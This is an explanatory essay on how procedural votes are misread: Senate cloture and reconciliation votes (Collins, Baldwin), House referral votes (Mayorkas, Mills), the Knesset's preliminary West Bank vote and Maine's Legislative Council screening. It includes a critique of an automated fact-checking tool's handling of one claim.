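The cloture vote and the vote on the motion to proceed are easy to confuse. The Senate held both in July 2025 to take up H.R. 3944, a spending bill. Congress Docket, an unofficial site that republishes Senate data, has a page for each vote. *Motion to Invoke Cloture* (2025) gives the cloture vote as 91 to 7, with "3/5" required. *On the Motion to Proceed H.R. 3944* (2025) gives the next day's vote as 90 to 8, with "1/2" required.

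The threshold for cloture depends on what the motion is about. On September 30, 2026, the Senate held two cloture votes that both ended 53 to 47. The U.S. Senate lists the one on the stock-trading bill as rejected and the one on Keith Sonderling's nomination for labor secretary as agreed to. Cloture on a nomination needs only a simple majority. An assistant that knew the tally and the type of motion, but not what the motion was about, couldn't tell whether it had passed.

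Budget reconciliation bills, which change taxes and spending to fit a budget plan that both chambers have adopted, avoid the 60-vote hurdle. The Senate can debate such a bill for at most 20 hours (News From The States, 2025), so opponents can't block it by prolonging debate and supporters don't need cloture. Senators can't filibuster the motion to proceed either. On June 28, 2025, according to the Congressional Record, Thune moved to proceed to the bill containing the Medicaid cuts and asked for a recorded vote. The roll call followed without debate or a cloture vote.

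In return, reconciliation restricts what a bill can include. Senators can object to provisions that don't affect federal spending or revenue, and supporters generally need 60 votes to keep them. But senators get a better chance to change the bill than they often do under ordinary rules. After debate time runs out, they can keep offering amendments and voting on them in quick succession, in a "vote-a-rama".

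### Collins and the Medicaid cuts

The bill was H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would reduce federal Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over a decade, and that its Medicaid provisions would leave 7.5 million more people uninsured. The Senate voted 51 to 49 to take up the bill, with Collins in favor. On July 1 she voted against passing it, as did Thom Tillis, Rand Paul and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus. Vice President Vance broke the 50-50 tie, and the bill passed.

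In June 2026 Graham Platner, the Democratic candidate in Maine, ran an ad saying that Collins "sided with Trump" to give billionaires a handout paid for by cuts to Medicaid and food stamps. Platner withdrew in July, and the party chose Troy Jackson to replace him, according to Ballotpedia's *Collins and Jackson to face off* (2026). By mid-August an outside group, Affordable Maine, had spent more than $473,000 on an ad in which a nurse says Collins "voted to support Donald Trump on the largest Medicaid cut in history".

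Someone checking these ads would first have to work out which vote they referred to. Platner's ad didn't name the bill, but it cited an article whose headline said Collins would support "advancing" it. Affordable Maine's ad cited only a post by the health charity Partners In Health, published more than five weeks before either vote. An assistant that searched for Collins's vote on the bill could easily find her vote against passage and never mention her earlier vote to take it up.

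In *Platner says Collins sided with Trump to cut Medicaid, SNAP*, Sherman (2026) rated Platner's claim False. FactCheck.org reached a similar conclusion about Affordable Maine's claim. Both emphasized that Collins voted against the bill and had warned beforehand that she might. She said when she voted to proceed that this did "not in any way predict" her vote on passage, which would depend on whether the bill changed substantially. Sherman adds that Collins voted for several amendments to protect Medicaid, including some from Democrats.

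The fact-checkers are right about the ads' wording, because most people who hear that a senator "voted to support" a cut will assume she voted to enact it. But her final vote doesn't cancel the earlier one, which helped bring the bill to the floor.

#### Was her vote "pivotal"?

Democrats have argued that the earlier vote mattered more. In *Susan Collins' New Ad Falsely Claims She Fought Medicaid Cuts*, the Maine Democratic Party responded to a Collins ad that correctly said she had voted "against the bill to cut Medicaid". The party called her vote to proceed "key", "pivotal" and "decisive", and said in its headline that the vote "made them law". But the motion only opened debate. The cuts became law after both chambers approved the same text and Trump signed it on July 4.

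Republicans held 53 seats, so they could lose three votes on either question and still win with Vance's help.

| Vote | Republicans opposed | Result | If Collins had switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to proceed, June 28 | 2 | Agreed to, 51–49 | 50–50, with Vance ready to break the tie |
| Passage, July 1 | 3 | Passed, 50–50 plus Vance | Passed, 51–49 |

Vance had gone to the Capitol that Saturday night in case of a tie, according to CBS News' *Senate advances Trump's "big, beautiful bill" in narrow vote* (2025). Collins later said that a no vote from her "wouldn't have mattered anyway", and on the final count she was right. Her no vote on passage, which her campaign advertised, did not affect the outcome either.

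Collins's critics have a better argument if they look at the bargaining instead of the final count. The Washington Times (2025) reported that leaders held the vote open for almost four hours while they negotiated with reluctant Republicans. Lisa Murkowski voted yes nearly two hours in, and four other senators followed about two hours later. California Insider's *Senate Advances Republican Megabill in Procedural Vote* described Collins and Josh Hawley as "pivotal holdouts" who had announced that day that they would vote to advance the bill. If both had joined Paul and Tillis in voting no, the motion would have failed.

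So the leaders needed the cooperation of several senators, including Collins, but that doesn't make her vote "decisive". A failed motion also wouldn't necessarily have killed the bill, because the leaders could have made concessions and tried again.

The votes between June 28 and July 1 complicate the story further. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded Collins voting for a Democratic motion to send the bill back to committee over jobs, which failed 48 to 51. A similar motion about Medicaid, from Democratic Senator Ron Wyden, failed 47 to 53, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Wyden Motion to Commit* (2025). That split matches the size of the two parties, so Collins almost certainly voted no.

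Neither fact-check mentions the Wyden motion. The motion would be better evidence for the Democrats than the vote to open debate, since it was specifically about Medicaid. It still wouldn't show that Collins wanted the cuts, because sending the bill back to committee would have delayed all of it, including the tax relief she supported.

#### Does she usually defer to the leader?

Collins told Maine Public, a broadcaster, that the majority leader of either party "always has the right to determine which bills come to the floor", except in very few circumstances. Billy Kobin of the Bangor Daily News compared this with her record in a July 2025 article, which the Maine Democratic Party circulated. Kobin found that Collins had voted against advancing:

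- a Republican budget proposal in 2011, when Democrats controlled the Senate
- the Republican effort to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017
- President Biden's American Rescue Plan Act in 2021
- Biden's Inflation Reduction Act in 2022
- Trump's request to cancel about $9 billion in approved spending, in July 2025, two weeks after the Medicaid vote

These votes show that Collins doesn't always defer, but she had left room for exceptions. Five prominent cases aren't enough to show whether she usually defers. That would require counting all the motions to proceed during her career and how many she opposed.

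They are still relevant because each of the five, like the 2025 bill, could advance by a simple majority. Collins had therefore voted against motions like this one when she disliked the measure, under leaders of both parties. Deference may have been part of her reason in June 2025, but it can't be all of it. An assistant should attribute the explanation to her and mention the exceptions, without claiming to know her real motive.

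A fair short answer to the ads would be: "Collins voted to begin debate on the bill that cut Medicaid, then voted against passing it. Switching either vote would not have changed the result."

### Baldwin and the stock-trading bill

H.R. 7008, the Stop Insider Trading Act, would bar members of Congress, their spouses and their dependent children from buying stocks. They could keep stocks they already own, and sell them after giving seven to 14 days' public notice. Violators could owe the greater of $2,000 or 10% of the transaction, plus any profit. The bill makes an exception for widely held investment funds.

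The House passed the bill in July 2026. On September 30 the Senate voted 53 to 47 for cloture on the motion to proceed, seven votes short of the 60 required, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers' stock trading bill falls short in Senate* (2026). The U.S. Senate lists no later roll call on the bill through December 1.

The Senate Republicans posted their claim about Baldwin on November 11. Semblen's *@SenatorBaldwin voted against a stock trading ban less than two months ago* (2026) reproduces the post and the text of an attached image of the official roll call. The image includes the question, the three-fifths requirement, the tally and "Baldwin (D-WI), Nay", so a reader who knew Senate procedure could have used it to correct the post.

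Baldwin's nay was a vote against ending debate, and it helped keep the bill off the floor. Her vote alone didn't decide the result, because at least seven of the 47 senators who voted nay would have had to switch for cloture to succeed. But the 47 together did stop the bill, so it isn't enough to reply that the vote was on cloture.

The word "ban" is a larger problem. Roll Call reported that both Republicans and Democrats conceded the bill fell short of a full ban, since lawmakers could still profit from sales. It also exempted the president, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *House Democrats rage over GOP stock trading "set-up"* (2026) quotes Representative Joe Morelle, a Democrat who had worked on a bipartisan ban, as saying that "to call this a stock trading ban is disgraceful". "Voted to block a bill restricting stock purchases by members of Congress" would be more accurate, although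 it still leaves out half of the bill.

### A bill with two subjects

Before the House vote, Republicans added a requirement that voters show photo identification in federal elections, whether voting in person or by mail, with exceptions for groups such as military voters. A member who voted against the bill could have objected to the ID requirement, the rest of the bill, or both, and the roll call doesn't show which. The British amendment on grooming gangs had the same problem because it combined a call for an inquiry with a block on a children's bill.

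Republicans had used the House vote in the same way. By August an advocacy group, Choose Freedom Inc., had put $9 million into ads in nearly 20 districts. Most of the ads praised Republicans who had supported the bill, but one attacked Representative Gabe Vasquez, a New Mexico Democrat, saying he "voted against the bill that would stop insider trading". The House had voted on passage, so he did vote against the bill. His campaign replied that he had never owned or traded individual stocks and had repeatedly pushed to ban trading.

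In *Democrats Voted Against Stock Trading Ban Bill*, a fact-check for Lead Stories, Payne (2026) found that a viral post about the House vote lacked context because it left out the photo-ID provision. The post also said that "Congress has passed" the bill when only the House had, a simpler error that Payne doesn't point out.

#### Each party's explanation

Senate Democrats said they opposed the bill because its trading restrictions were too weak and its photo-ID provision would gut mail voting, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block bill to limit lawmakers' stock trades* (2026). Chuck Schumer called the provision a "poison pill", an addition intended to make the other side reject a bill. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat in the House, had already explained her own vote this way in *Rep. Haley Stevens Votes No on Cynical Voter Suppression Effort* (2026), a statement that also called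 for banning members of Congress from owning individual stocks.

Thomas Massie of Kentucky, a Republican who voted for the bill, agreed with part of this account. He wrote that his party had added the provision to get Democrats "to vote against the stock trading ban" so that Republicans could use those votes in the November election. This is one member's view of his colleagues' motives, but he had no obvious partisan reason to offer it.

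Republicans said Democrats were looking for excuses, and Thune said they "can't take yes for an answer". Saksa (2026) reports in *GOP voter ID bill falls short in Senate* that he also openly described the bill as "a photo ID law coupled with a ban on insider trading". In March, Schumer had said that Democrats support "commonsense voter ID proposals", which Thune's office cited in *Democrats Twist Themselves In Knots to Oppose Popular Voter ID Requirements* as evidence of inconsistency. Democrats can support some kinds of voter identification and oppose this one without contradicting themselves, but it would be unfair for them to describe every such requirement as unacceptable.

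Two other Senate votes help test these explanations. On August 8, the Senate rejected cloture on taking up a stand-alone photo-ID bill, 52 to 46. When Republican leaders brought the combined bill to the floor seven weeks later, they had good reason to expect it to fail because of the photo-ID provision.

But the photo-ID provision may not have been the only obstacle. Minutes after the stock-trading vote, most Democrats voted to block a bill on the electricity costs of data centers. It failed 57 to 43, with four Democrats in favor. Democrats complained that the bill didn't go far enough, according to Roll Call's *'Toothless messaging'?* (2026). They had made the same complaint about the stock-trading restrictions, so they might have blocked those even without the photo-ID provision. A vote on the restrictions alone would have been more informative.

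#### Could Democrats have taken it up and then changed it?

Republicans could also argue that Baldwin should have voted to begin debate, tried to amend the bill, and opposed it later if that failed, as Collins did. Democrats would have kept a second chance to block it, because ordinary legislation usually faces another 60-vote cloture vote before passage. In this respect, opening debate would have been less risky for Baldwin than it was for Collins, because once the Senate took up the reconciliation bill, its supporters needed only a simple majority to pass it.

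Baldwin would have had less chance than Collins of changing the bill, though. Democrats didn't have the votes to remove the photo-ID provision alone, and Thune could have blocked their amendments by filling the amendment tree. Collins had a much better opportunity to propose changes because hers was a reconciliation bill, although the changes she proposed weren't enough to win her support. So it's reasonable to criticize Baldwin for not voting to debate the bill, but that doesn't show that she opposed restrictions on stock trading.

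#### The same claim in reverse

Democrats have made a very similar accusation about a stricter bill from Josh Hawley, which would have banned lawmakers, the president and the vice president from owning or trading stocks. A Senate committee approved it 8 to 7 in the summer of 2025, with Hawley the only Republican in favor. The Democratic National Committee's *Senate Republicans Vote To Keep Lining Their Own Pockets* turned this vote into the claim that "Senate Republicans voted against a ban on stock trading".

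Seven Republicans did vote no, but the party had 53 senators. The headline also said that Republicans had voted to "reject" the ban, though the committee had sent it forward. Over a year later, the full Senate still hadn't voted on the bill. An assistant that adds missing context about Baldwin should also explain this when someone asks about the Republicans.

### An automated check of the Baldwin post

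Semblen, the site that reproduced the post, uses an AI model to flag rhetorical techniques in political messages and searches for sources on the claims they contain. Its page on the Baldwin post shows what can go wrong, but it is a single check by a specialized tool, so we can't use it to estimate how often assistants make such mistakes.

The model flagged no rhetorical techniques. Semblen then checked the post's sentence and six statements from its image:

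| Claim | Semblen's finding |
|---|---|
| Baldwin voted against a stock trading ban | Unsettled; no source found |
| Baldwin voted nay | Unsettled; three sources, all on other subjects |
| The Senate rejected cloture on taking up H.R. 7008 | Unsettled; the source didn't give the bill number |
| The tally was 53–47 | Unsettled; no source found |
| The vote took place on September 30 at 11:58 a.m. | Supported |
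| Cloture required three-fifths | Supported |
| H.R. 7008 is a bill to restrict lawmakers' stocks | True, but missing the photo-ID provision |

Semblen was right not to treat the image as proof, because anyone can alter a screenshot. But the image gave the vote number and date, which were enough to find the official roll call. The search on Baldwin's vote instead returned an article about Wisconsin's 2024 Senate election and two fact-checks of unrelated statements she had made. Roll Call's article on the parties' campaign messages reports that every Democrat voted no and links to the Senate's page, which would have settled the matter.

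Semblen also failed to connect the evidence it found. It used a Roll Call report to check whether the Senate had rejected cloture, but found no source for the 53 to 47 tally, even though that report gives it. It left the rejection unsettled because Roll Call hadn't identified the bill as H.R. 7008. But Roll Call had called it the Stop Insider Trading Act, and the Lead Stories article that Semblen cited elsewhere on the page gives both the name and the number. Semblen appears to have checked each claim separately, without using what it had found for the others.

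Semblen put the most useful context, the photo-ID provision, in its finding on the bill's number and title, which hardly anyone would dispute, and left it out of the finding on the main claim. It confirmed the three-fifths requirement but didn't explain that this was why 53 yeas lost, or that Baldwin's nay was on whether to end debate. A reader could read all seven findings without learning what the Senate had decided.

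Semblen shows a claim as wrong or misleading only if it can cite an established fact-checker or an independent primary source, and if its confidence isn't low. This caution makes false accusations less likely, and nothing on the page misstates how Baldwin voted. But a reader who sees "The sources we found don't settle it" beside an official vote might suspect that the Republicans had invented the vote.

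A different search result could have led to the opposite mistake. Media Bias Fact Check's *Did Democrats vote against a bill* (2026), which summarizes other organizations' fact-checks, rated the House claim a "BLATANT LIE", although Payne had found only missing context. The harsher rating applies to the claim that the bill contained "only" a stock-trading ban. Payne used that word to frame the question, but it wasn't in the viral post. An assistant that relied on the summary might say the claim about Baldwin was also a lie, even though it was about a different vote and she did vote nay.

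## Votes to send a measure to committee: impeachment, censure and a West Bank bill

A vote to refer a measure to committee is harder to interpret than a vote to table it, because the measure survives and the committee may never act on it, hold it for months, or rewrite it and send it back for a vote. So readers can't tell from the word "referred" whether members were helping the measure or getting rid of it.

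In April 2026 Representative Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, introduced a resolution to expel Cory Mills, a Florida Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1193* (2026) shows that the resolution was referred to the Ethics Committee the same day, a routine step done without a vote. A post accusing anyone of "voting to bury" it in committee would therefore be false.

The House votes on whether to refer a resolution to committee when a member forces it to the floor. West Hawaii Today's *House pushes off impeachment of Homeland Secretary Mayorkas* describes the rule that lets a single member do this for certain resolutions, including impeachments. Opponents can then move to table the resolution or refer it. If neither motion succeeds, the House debates the resolution and votes on it. A vote to refer therefore takes the resolution off the floor. In Israel's parliament,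 the Knesset, a member's bill normally goes to committee only after it wins a preliminary vote, so referral there moves the bill forward.

The four questions have different answers for three votes of this kind:

| | Mayorkas impeachment, 2023 | Mills censure, 2025 | West Bank bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Refer to the Homeland Security Committee? | Refer to the Ethics Committee? | Approve the bill at its preliminary stage? |
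| Effect of a yes | Took impeachment off the floor | Took censure off the floor | Sent the bill to committee for more work |
| Effect of a no | Kept impeachment on the floor | Kept censure on the floor | Removed the bill from the agenda |
| Result | 209–201 | 310–103 | 25–24 |
| Yes votes that had to switch to change it | 4 | 104 | 1 |
| Next step | House impeached him three months later | Ethics Committee investigation continued | Three more votes needed to become law |

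### The Mayorkas impeachment

On November 13, 2023, Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, forced the House to take up her resolution to impeach Alejandro Mayorkas, President Biden's homeland security secretary. The resolution accused him of failing to control the border. The Congressional Record's *Raising a Question of the Privileges of the House* (2023) shows that Katherine Clark, a Democratic leader, moved to refer it to the Homeland Security Committee. The House agreed, 209 to 201. Eight Republicans joined all 201 Democrats who voted: Cliff Bentz, Ken Buck, John Duarte, Virginia Foxx, Darrell Issa, Tom McClintock, Patrick McHenry and Mike Turner.

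Some news outlets treated this as a decision on impeachment. The clearest example is Axios' headline, *House votes against impeaching DHS Secretary Mayorkas* (2023). Axios also wrote in the article's first sentence that the House voted "to kill" the resolution. The Washington Times (2023) wrote that the eight Republicans had voted "to rescue" Mayorkas.

These descriptions had some basis. If even four of the eight had voted no, the motion would have failed, because a tie defeats a motion in the House, and impeachment would have stayed on the floor. According to CBS News, Democrats had been expected to try to table the resolution but chose referral because moderate Republicans would find it easier to support. CBS News judged that referral had "a similar effect" to tabling, and the committee did not have to act.

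But the House hadn't decided whether to impeach Mayorkas. Duarte told Axios that he opposed an impeachment that "hasn't gone through regular order", meaning the usual committee process, and that the House had little time before a government funding deadline that Friday. The resolution went to the Homeland Security Committee, which Republicans controlled and whose chairman, Mark Green, was already investigating Mayorkas. It had a much better chance of returning from there than from a committee whose leaders opposed it.

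The committee rewrote the resolution and approved it 18 to 15 (The Lobby News, *H.Res. 863*), and it returned to the House floor in February 2024, when Green called it up. LegiScan's *Votes* shows that the House rejected impeachment 214 to 216 on February 6, voted 216 to 211 on February 13 to reconsider, and then impeached Mayorkas 214 to 213. The Senate dismissed the charges that April.

Six of the eight Republicans voted for impeachment on February 6, while Buck and McClintock voted no. A vote against referral did not necessarily mean support for impeachment either. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, voted against both referral in November and impeachment in February.

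In the February 6 roll call, the House was tied at 215 when Blake Moore, a Utah Republican who supported impeachment, changed his vote to no. Only a member on the winning side can ask the House to reconsider, so Moore's switch allowed Republicans to try again. An assistant that lists him among the opponents of impeachment would mislead the user, even though the roll call records his vote as a no.

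The accurate reply to the claim about the eight is that they voted to send the impeachment to committee, and that six of them supported it when it came back. That support came after November 2023, so a model that learned mainly from that month's coverage might still tell users that the House had killed the impeachment. The assistant needs to search for what happened later.

The official pages contain some traps as well:

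- The Congressional Record first reports that "the noes appeared to have it". That was the presiding officer's impression of a voice vote, and the recorded vote reversed it.
- The entry ends with "A motion to reconsider was laid on the table". This routine step makes the result final. It doesn't mean that the House tabled the impeachment.
- LegiScan marks the referral "Passed" on a page about the impeachment resolution, which a hasty reader could take to mean that the impeachment passed in November.
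- LegiScan labels the resolution "HR863", although in Congress "H.R. 863" refers to a bill and this was H.Res. 863.

### The Mills censure

Two years later, Mace forced action on a resolution to censure (formally and publicly rebuke) Mills and remove him from two committees. The resolution cited allegations that he had assaulted one woman, threatened another, broken financial rules, and misrepresented his military service. Mills denied wrongdoing.

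Mills himself moved to refer the resolution to the Ethics Committee. He told the House that the accusations would prove false and that cooperating with the committee was "my top priority", according to the Congressional Record. On November 19, 2025, the House agreed to the referral by 310 to 103, with 12 members voting "present". The House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday, November 19th, 2025* (2025) shows that Republicans voted 204 to 8 in favor and Democrats 106 to 95.

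The 12 members who voted "present" included Michael Guest and Mark DeSaulnier, the Ethics Committee's chairman and top Democrat. They may have wanted to avoid taking a side in a case their committee would have to judge. An assistant shouldn't count a "present" vote as support for Mills or as an attempt to dodge the question.

#### Protection or due process?

The Washington Times (2025) interpreted the vote as a willingness to let Mills defend himself before the House decided whether to punish him. TribLive reported that Mace called the Ethics Committee's announcement of its investigation a "naked attempt to kill my resolution". When she introduced the expulsion resolution the following April, her office said in a press release, *Rep. Nancy Mace Introduces Resolution To Expel Cory Mills From Congress* (2026), that "the swamp protected him".

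The timing gives Mace's argument some support. *'You're a disgrace'* (Peller, 2025) reports that the Ethics Committee had set up a subcommittee to investigate Mills before the House voted. The investigation therefore didn't depend on the referral, whose immediate effect was to spare members a vote on censure. The committee also had time before the vote to look into some of the allegations. Mace's resolution says the Office of Congressional Conduct, which screens complaints about House members, sent the committee a report on Mills's finances in August 2024.

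There was also a reasonable case for waiting. Schneid (2026) reports in *Florida Rep. Cory Mills Loses Primary After Scandal-Filled Campaign* that a Florida judge had issued an injunction against Mills over one former girlfriend's complaint. But the woman in the alleged assault had retracted her account, and police hadn't charged him. A committee can take testimony and sort out claims like these, while the House would have had to vote on all of them at once.

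The two readings are compatible. A member could believe that Mills deserved an investigation first and also be glad to avoid the vote. "She voted to send the Mills censure to the Ethics Committee" is accurate, while "she voted to protect an abuser" assumes her motive and a finding of abuse that the House hadn't made.

#### The same question a day earlier

The day before, Republicans had tried to censure Stacey Plaskett, the Democratic delegate from the Virgin Islands, over her contacts with Jeffrey Epstein during a congressional hearing. Democrats supported sending that resolution to the Ethics Committee too, but the motion failed by one vote, 213 to 214, according to the House Republican Cloakroom's *Tuesday, November 18th, 2025* (2025).

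| Motion to refer | Republicans, yes–no | Democrats, yes–no |
|---|---|---|
| Plaskett, November 18 | 2–214 | 211–0 |
| Mills, November 19 | 204–8 | 106–95 |

Nearly all Republicans opposed a referral for Plaskett and supported one for Mills. Democrats unanimously supported the referral for Plaskett, but almost half of those voting yes or no opposed the one for Mills. Differences between the cases could justify different votes. For example, the Ethics Committee had just opened an investigation into Mills, and the allegations against him covered far more than one hearing. But an assistant that describes one party's referral as due process and the other's as protection should be able to point to such a difference.

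The Plaskett censure then failed. Some Republicans blamed alleged behind-the-scenes maneuvering by Mills, according to The Daily Signal. The two roll calls fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with members judging each case separately, so an assistant should present the maneuvering as an allegation.

#### What the committee did with the time

Referral to the Ethics Committee can lead to punishment. In September 2026 the House voted 413 to 2 to censure Chuck Edwards, a North Carolina Republican, and adopt a committee report on his harassment of two former staff members, according to Roll Call's *Rep. Chuck Edwards censured by House after harassment probe* (2026).

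Mills may leave before the committee reaches that point. He lost his primary in August 2026, and his term ends in January. *House Ethics finds misconduct by three outgoing lawmakers* (Santaliz, 2026) reports that the committee published findings on three other departing members on November 23. It said the conduct of one of them, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, warranted consideration by the full House but that too little time remained for an adequate sanction. The committee had apparently not published a report on Mills by then. Mace's censure resolution will expire with this Congress in early January unless the House acts first.

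The Mayorkas referral looked like it would kill the measure but only delayed it. The Mills referral may end up killing the measure, although many members defended it as a delay. That would strengthen the complaint that the process failed, but it wouldn't establish what the 310 members intended, since they didn't know how long the committee would take or that Mills would lose his primary.

### The Knesset's West Bank vote

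On October 22, 2025, the Knesset voted 25 to 24 to advance a bill to apply Israeli sovereignty to settlements in the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967. Al-Quds' *The Knesset reveals details of two bills to annex the West Bank* (2025) quotes the Knesset's announcement of the tally. Avi Maoz, the only Knesset member from the far-right Noam party, sponsored the bill. A narrower bill covering one large settlement, Ma'ale Adumim, advanced 32 to 9.

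Both were private members' bills, which members of parliament introduce on their own initiative. The Knesset's *Private Members' Bills* sets out the rules for the early stages, and Climate Change Laws of the World summarizes the later ones:

1. The Knesset's presiding officers approve the bill for submission and lay it "on the Knesset table", which here means making it available to members.
2. After a wait of usually 45 days, the Knesset holds a preliminary debate and votes to approve the bill or remove it from the agenda.
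3. If the bill is approved, a committee prepares it for a first reading, where the full Knesset votes again.
4. The committee prepares it for a second reading and may propose amendments.
5. The Knesset votes on each article at the second reading, and on the whole bill at the third.

Government bills skip the preliminary vote, but Maoz's was a private member's bill and needed one. Passing that vote sent the bill to the Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee and did not change any law. If it had failed, it would have been removed from the agenda, and the Knesset generally could not have debated a similar private member's bill for six months.

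#### "Parliament voted to annex"

This claim treats the first of four votes as the last. *Qatar condemns in the strongest terms the Knesset’s approval of two laws* (2025), from Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes that mistake in its title but correctly refers to "preliminary approval of two draft laws" in its first sentence. An assistant that relied on the title would repeat the error and could cite an official source for it.

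The claim can also exaggerate what the bill covered. Prothom Alo's *Israeli lawmakers approve advancement of West Bank annexation bills* (2025) describes a proposal to annex "the entire West Bank". But the text Sokol quotes in *2 West Bank annexation bills get initial nod* (2025) refers to "the areas of settlement in Judea and Samaria", an Israeli name for the territory. The Knesset's announcement omitted the words "of settlement", which may explain the confusion.

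The bill also lacked the support of most of parliament, since only 25 of the Knesset's 120 members, about a fifth, voted for it. Sokol quotes an anonymous coalition insider who thought that a majority would vote to annex in a secret ballot, but we can't tell from this vote whether that is true. Earlier in 2025 the Knesset had overwhelmingly approved a non-binding motion for sovereignty in the West Bank. An assistant could easily combine the two votes and report that a large majority had passed an annexation bill.

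#### "It meant nothing"

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's Likud party dismissed the bills as "trolling" by the opposition, and Sokol thought it highly unlikely that Netanyahu would let either become law. But the vote allowed Maoz's bill to proceed, and it had political consequences. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that the legislation could threaten the ceasefire in Gaza, according to Al Manassa's *Knesset advances West Bank annexation bill in first vote* (2025). In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spanish Government condemns Israeli Parliament's preliminary approval of bill* (2025), Spain's government condemned the bill but acknowledged that it was "not yet legally valid".

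One person could have changed the result, unlike in the two House votes. Yuli Edelstein, the only Likud member to take part, voted yes, and Likud decided to remove him from the committee that would consider the bill. Sokol calls his vote "decisive", but the same was true of each of the other 24 yes votes. The absence of Likud's other members mattered just as much, because the party opposed the bill and one more no would have produced a tie and stopped it.

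The roll call also does not reliably show members' views on annexation. One faction of the ultra-Orthodox United Torah Judaism party supported Maoz's bill partly to expose what it saw as the government's hypocrisy. The other opposed it on the grounds that declaring sovereignty "at this time" would cause conflict with the United States. Likud's education minister, Yoav Kisch, spoke against the bill but called himself "a great believer in applying sovereignty".

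According to Israel Diaries' *Summary of bills before the Knesset by end of winter session*, a new Knesset can resume work only on bills that had already passed their first reading, not just a preliminary vote. The Knesset that voted in 2025 was due to end its term by October 2026, so an assistant answering now must check whether Maoz's bill passed a first reading before then. If it didn't, supporters would have to start again with a new bill.

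## Votes on whether a bill may enter a session: Maine's Legislative Council

Every two years, ten legislative leaders in Maine vote on which proposals may enter the coming session. Unlike a committee that receives a referred bill, they often have no text to read, because the proposals haven't been drafted yet. Politicians and partisan outlets then describe these votes as votes on the proposals themselves.

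### The rule and its exceptions

Each Maine legislature lasts two years and holds one regular session a year. The state constitution limits the second session to budget matters, emergency legislation, the governor's bills, citizens' initiatives, and matters the first session sent to committees for study. Bills carried over from the first year don't need new permission. Most other requests from legislators go to the Legislative Council, which consists of both parties' leaders in both chambers. In 2025 it had six Democrats and four Republicans.

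This screening matters because Maine otherwise lets legislators file bills freely. The state has one of the most open bill processes in the country, according to *Top Maine Democrats differ on limiting how many bills lawmakers can file* (Shepherd, 2026).

A request needs six yeas, a majority of the whole council, so an absence has the same effect as a no, as with cloture in the US Senate. The Maine Legislature's vote sheet for November 20, 2025, shows that nine requests failed 5–4 and another failed 5–3 on a day when Billy Bob Faulkingham, the House Republican leader, missed all but one of the votes. One of the ten failed requests came from the Senate president, Mattie Daughtry, who sits on the council.

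Legislators can appeal a rejection, and the council then votes again. The 2021 and 2025 rounds went as follows:

| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests screened | 330 | 258 |
| Accepted at first | 107 (32%) | 82 (32%) |
| Appeals | 105 | 81 |
| Accepted on appeal | 46 (44%) | 16 (20%) |

The council initially accepted the same share of requests in both years, but appeals were less than half as likely to succeed in 2025. An assistant that found only the October 2025 results would still be wrong about 16 requests.

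The council can also table a request. Unlike tabling in Congress, this leaves the request undecided.

### Two requests that came back

In April 2025, during a special session, Representative Bunker of Farmington asked to introduce a bill extending the probationary period for public safety dispatchers. The council refused, 1–7, according to the Maine Legislature's sheet for April 24. The second-session limits didn't apply yet, but the usual deadline for filing bills had passed.

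Bunker tried again with the same title for the 2026 session, and the council admitted the request 6–4 on October 23, according to the Maine Legislature's *Legislative Council Action on Legislative Bill Requests* (2025). All five Democrats who had voted no in April now voted yes, so their April votes did not show settled opposition to the idea. The sheet marks the request "Passed", but the vote only allowed Bunker to introduce a bill, so it would be wrong to report in October that the council had "passed" the longer probation.

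The April list also included a request from Representative Hasenfus of Readfield about the state of mind that prosecutors must prove for some forms of gross sexual assault. The council tabled it, and the sheet lists it separately from the six requests rejected that day but doesn't record who voted to table it. A request with a nearly identical title appeared in October under a new number and failed 1–9, then 2–7 on appeal. It would have been wrong to write in April that leaders had "killed" the proposal, and by December a report that they had only tabled it would have been out of date.

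### What a no can mean

The sheets don't include reasons for votes, but other sources sometimes do. *Legislative Council Blocks Proposal to Prevent Advanced Artificial Intelligence from Interfering with State Decisions* (Othot, 2023) covers an appeal by Senator Nicole Grohoski, a Democrat, who argued that her proposal was an emergency. The appeal failed 4–6, with two Democrats and all four Republicans against it. Two of the Republicans had different reasons for voting no. Senator Lisa Keim thought such a law was needed, but in the next session, while Representative Amy Arata objected to the idea itself because she thought the subject was beyond what a small state should take on.

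Council members can also vote no on a request because it duplicates another. In October 2025, Representative Matthew Moonen, the House Democratic leader, had a request before the council for a bill to let certain grocery stores keep selling tobacco despite a ban on tobacco sales in pharmacies. The council rejected it 0–10, with Moonen voting no, but admitted a similar request from Senator Chip Curry 9–1, with Moonen voting yes. The council probably wanted one bill on the subject instead of two. A post saying that Moonen "voted against" the exemption would cite a real vote but get his position backwards.

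Some members may have voted no because they wanted to hear more first. Another October request, which aimed to increase the accountability of people involved in commercial sexual exploitation and human trafficking, failed 3–7, with five Democrats and two Republicans opposed. Four weeks later, the council admitted it 9–0 on appeal. The sponsor could explain the proposal at the appeal, so members may have learned something that changed their minds, but the record doesn't show what.

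Partisanship also explains a large part of the results, but not every rejection. In October the council split exactly along party lines on 97 requests. Democrats admitted 52 of them and rejected the other 45. But the council also rejected 51 requests by votes of 0–10, including one from the Democratic speaker of the House, Ryan Fecteau.

### The ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse images

The rejected request that drew the most attention was "An Act to Make Artificial Intelligence-generated Child Pornography Illegal", from Representative Amy Roeder, a Democrat. It failed on a 5–5 vote in October. Five of the six Democrats voted no, and the sixth, Lori Gramlich, voted yes with all four Republicans.

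The Maine Wire, a news site run by the conservative Maine Policy Institute, covered the vote in *Maine's Legislative Council Cherry Picks Which Proposals Will and Won't be Considered* (Othot, 2025). Othot wrote that "five Democrats voted to kill" the proposal and linked to an article headlined "Maine Democrats Vote Down Proposed Bill to Ban AI Child Porn". No widely shared social media post about the vote appears to be documented, so it is unclear how far the claim spread.

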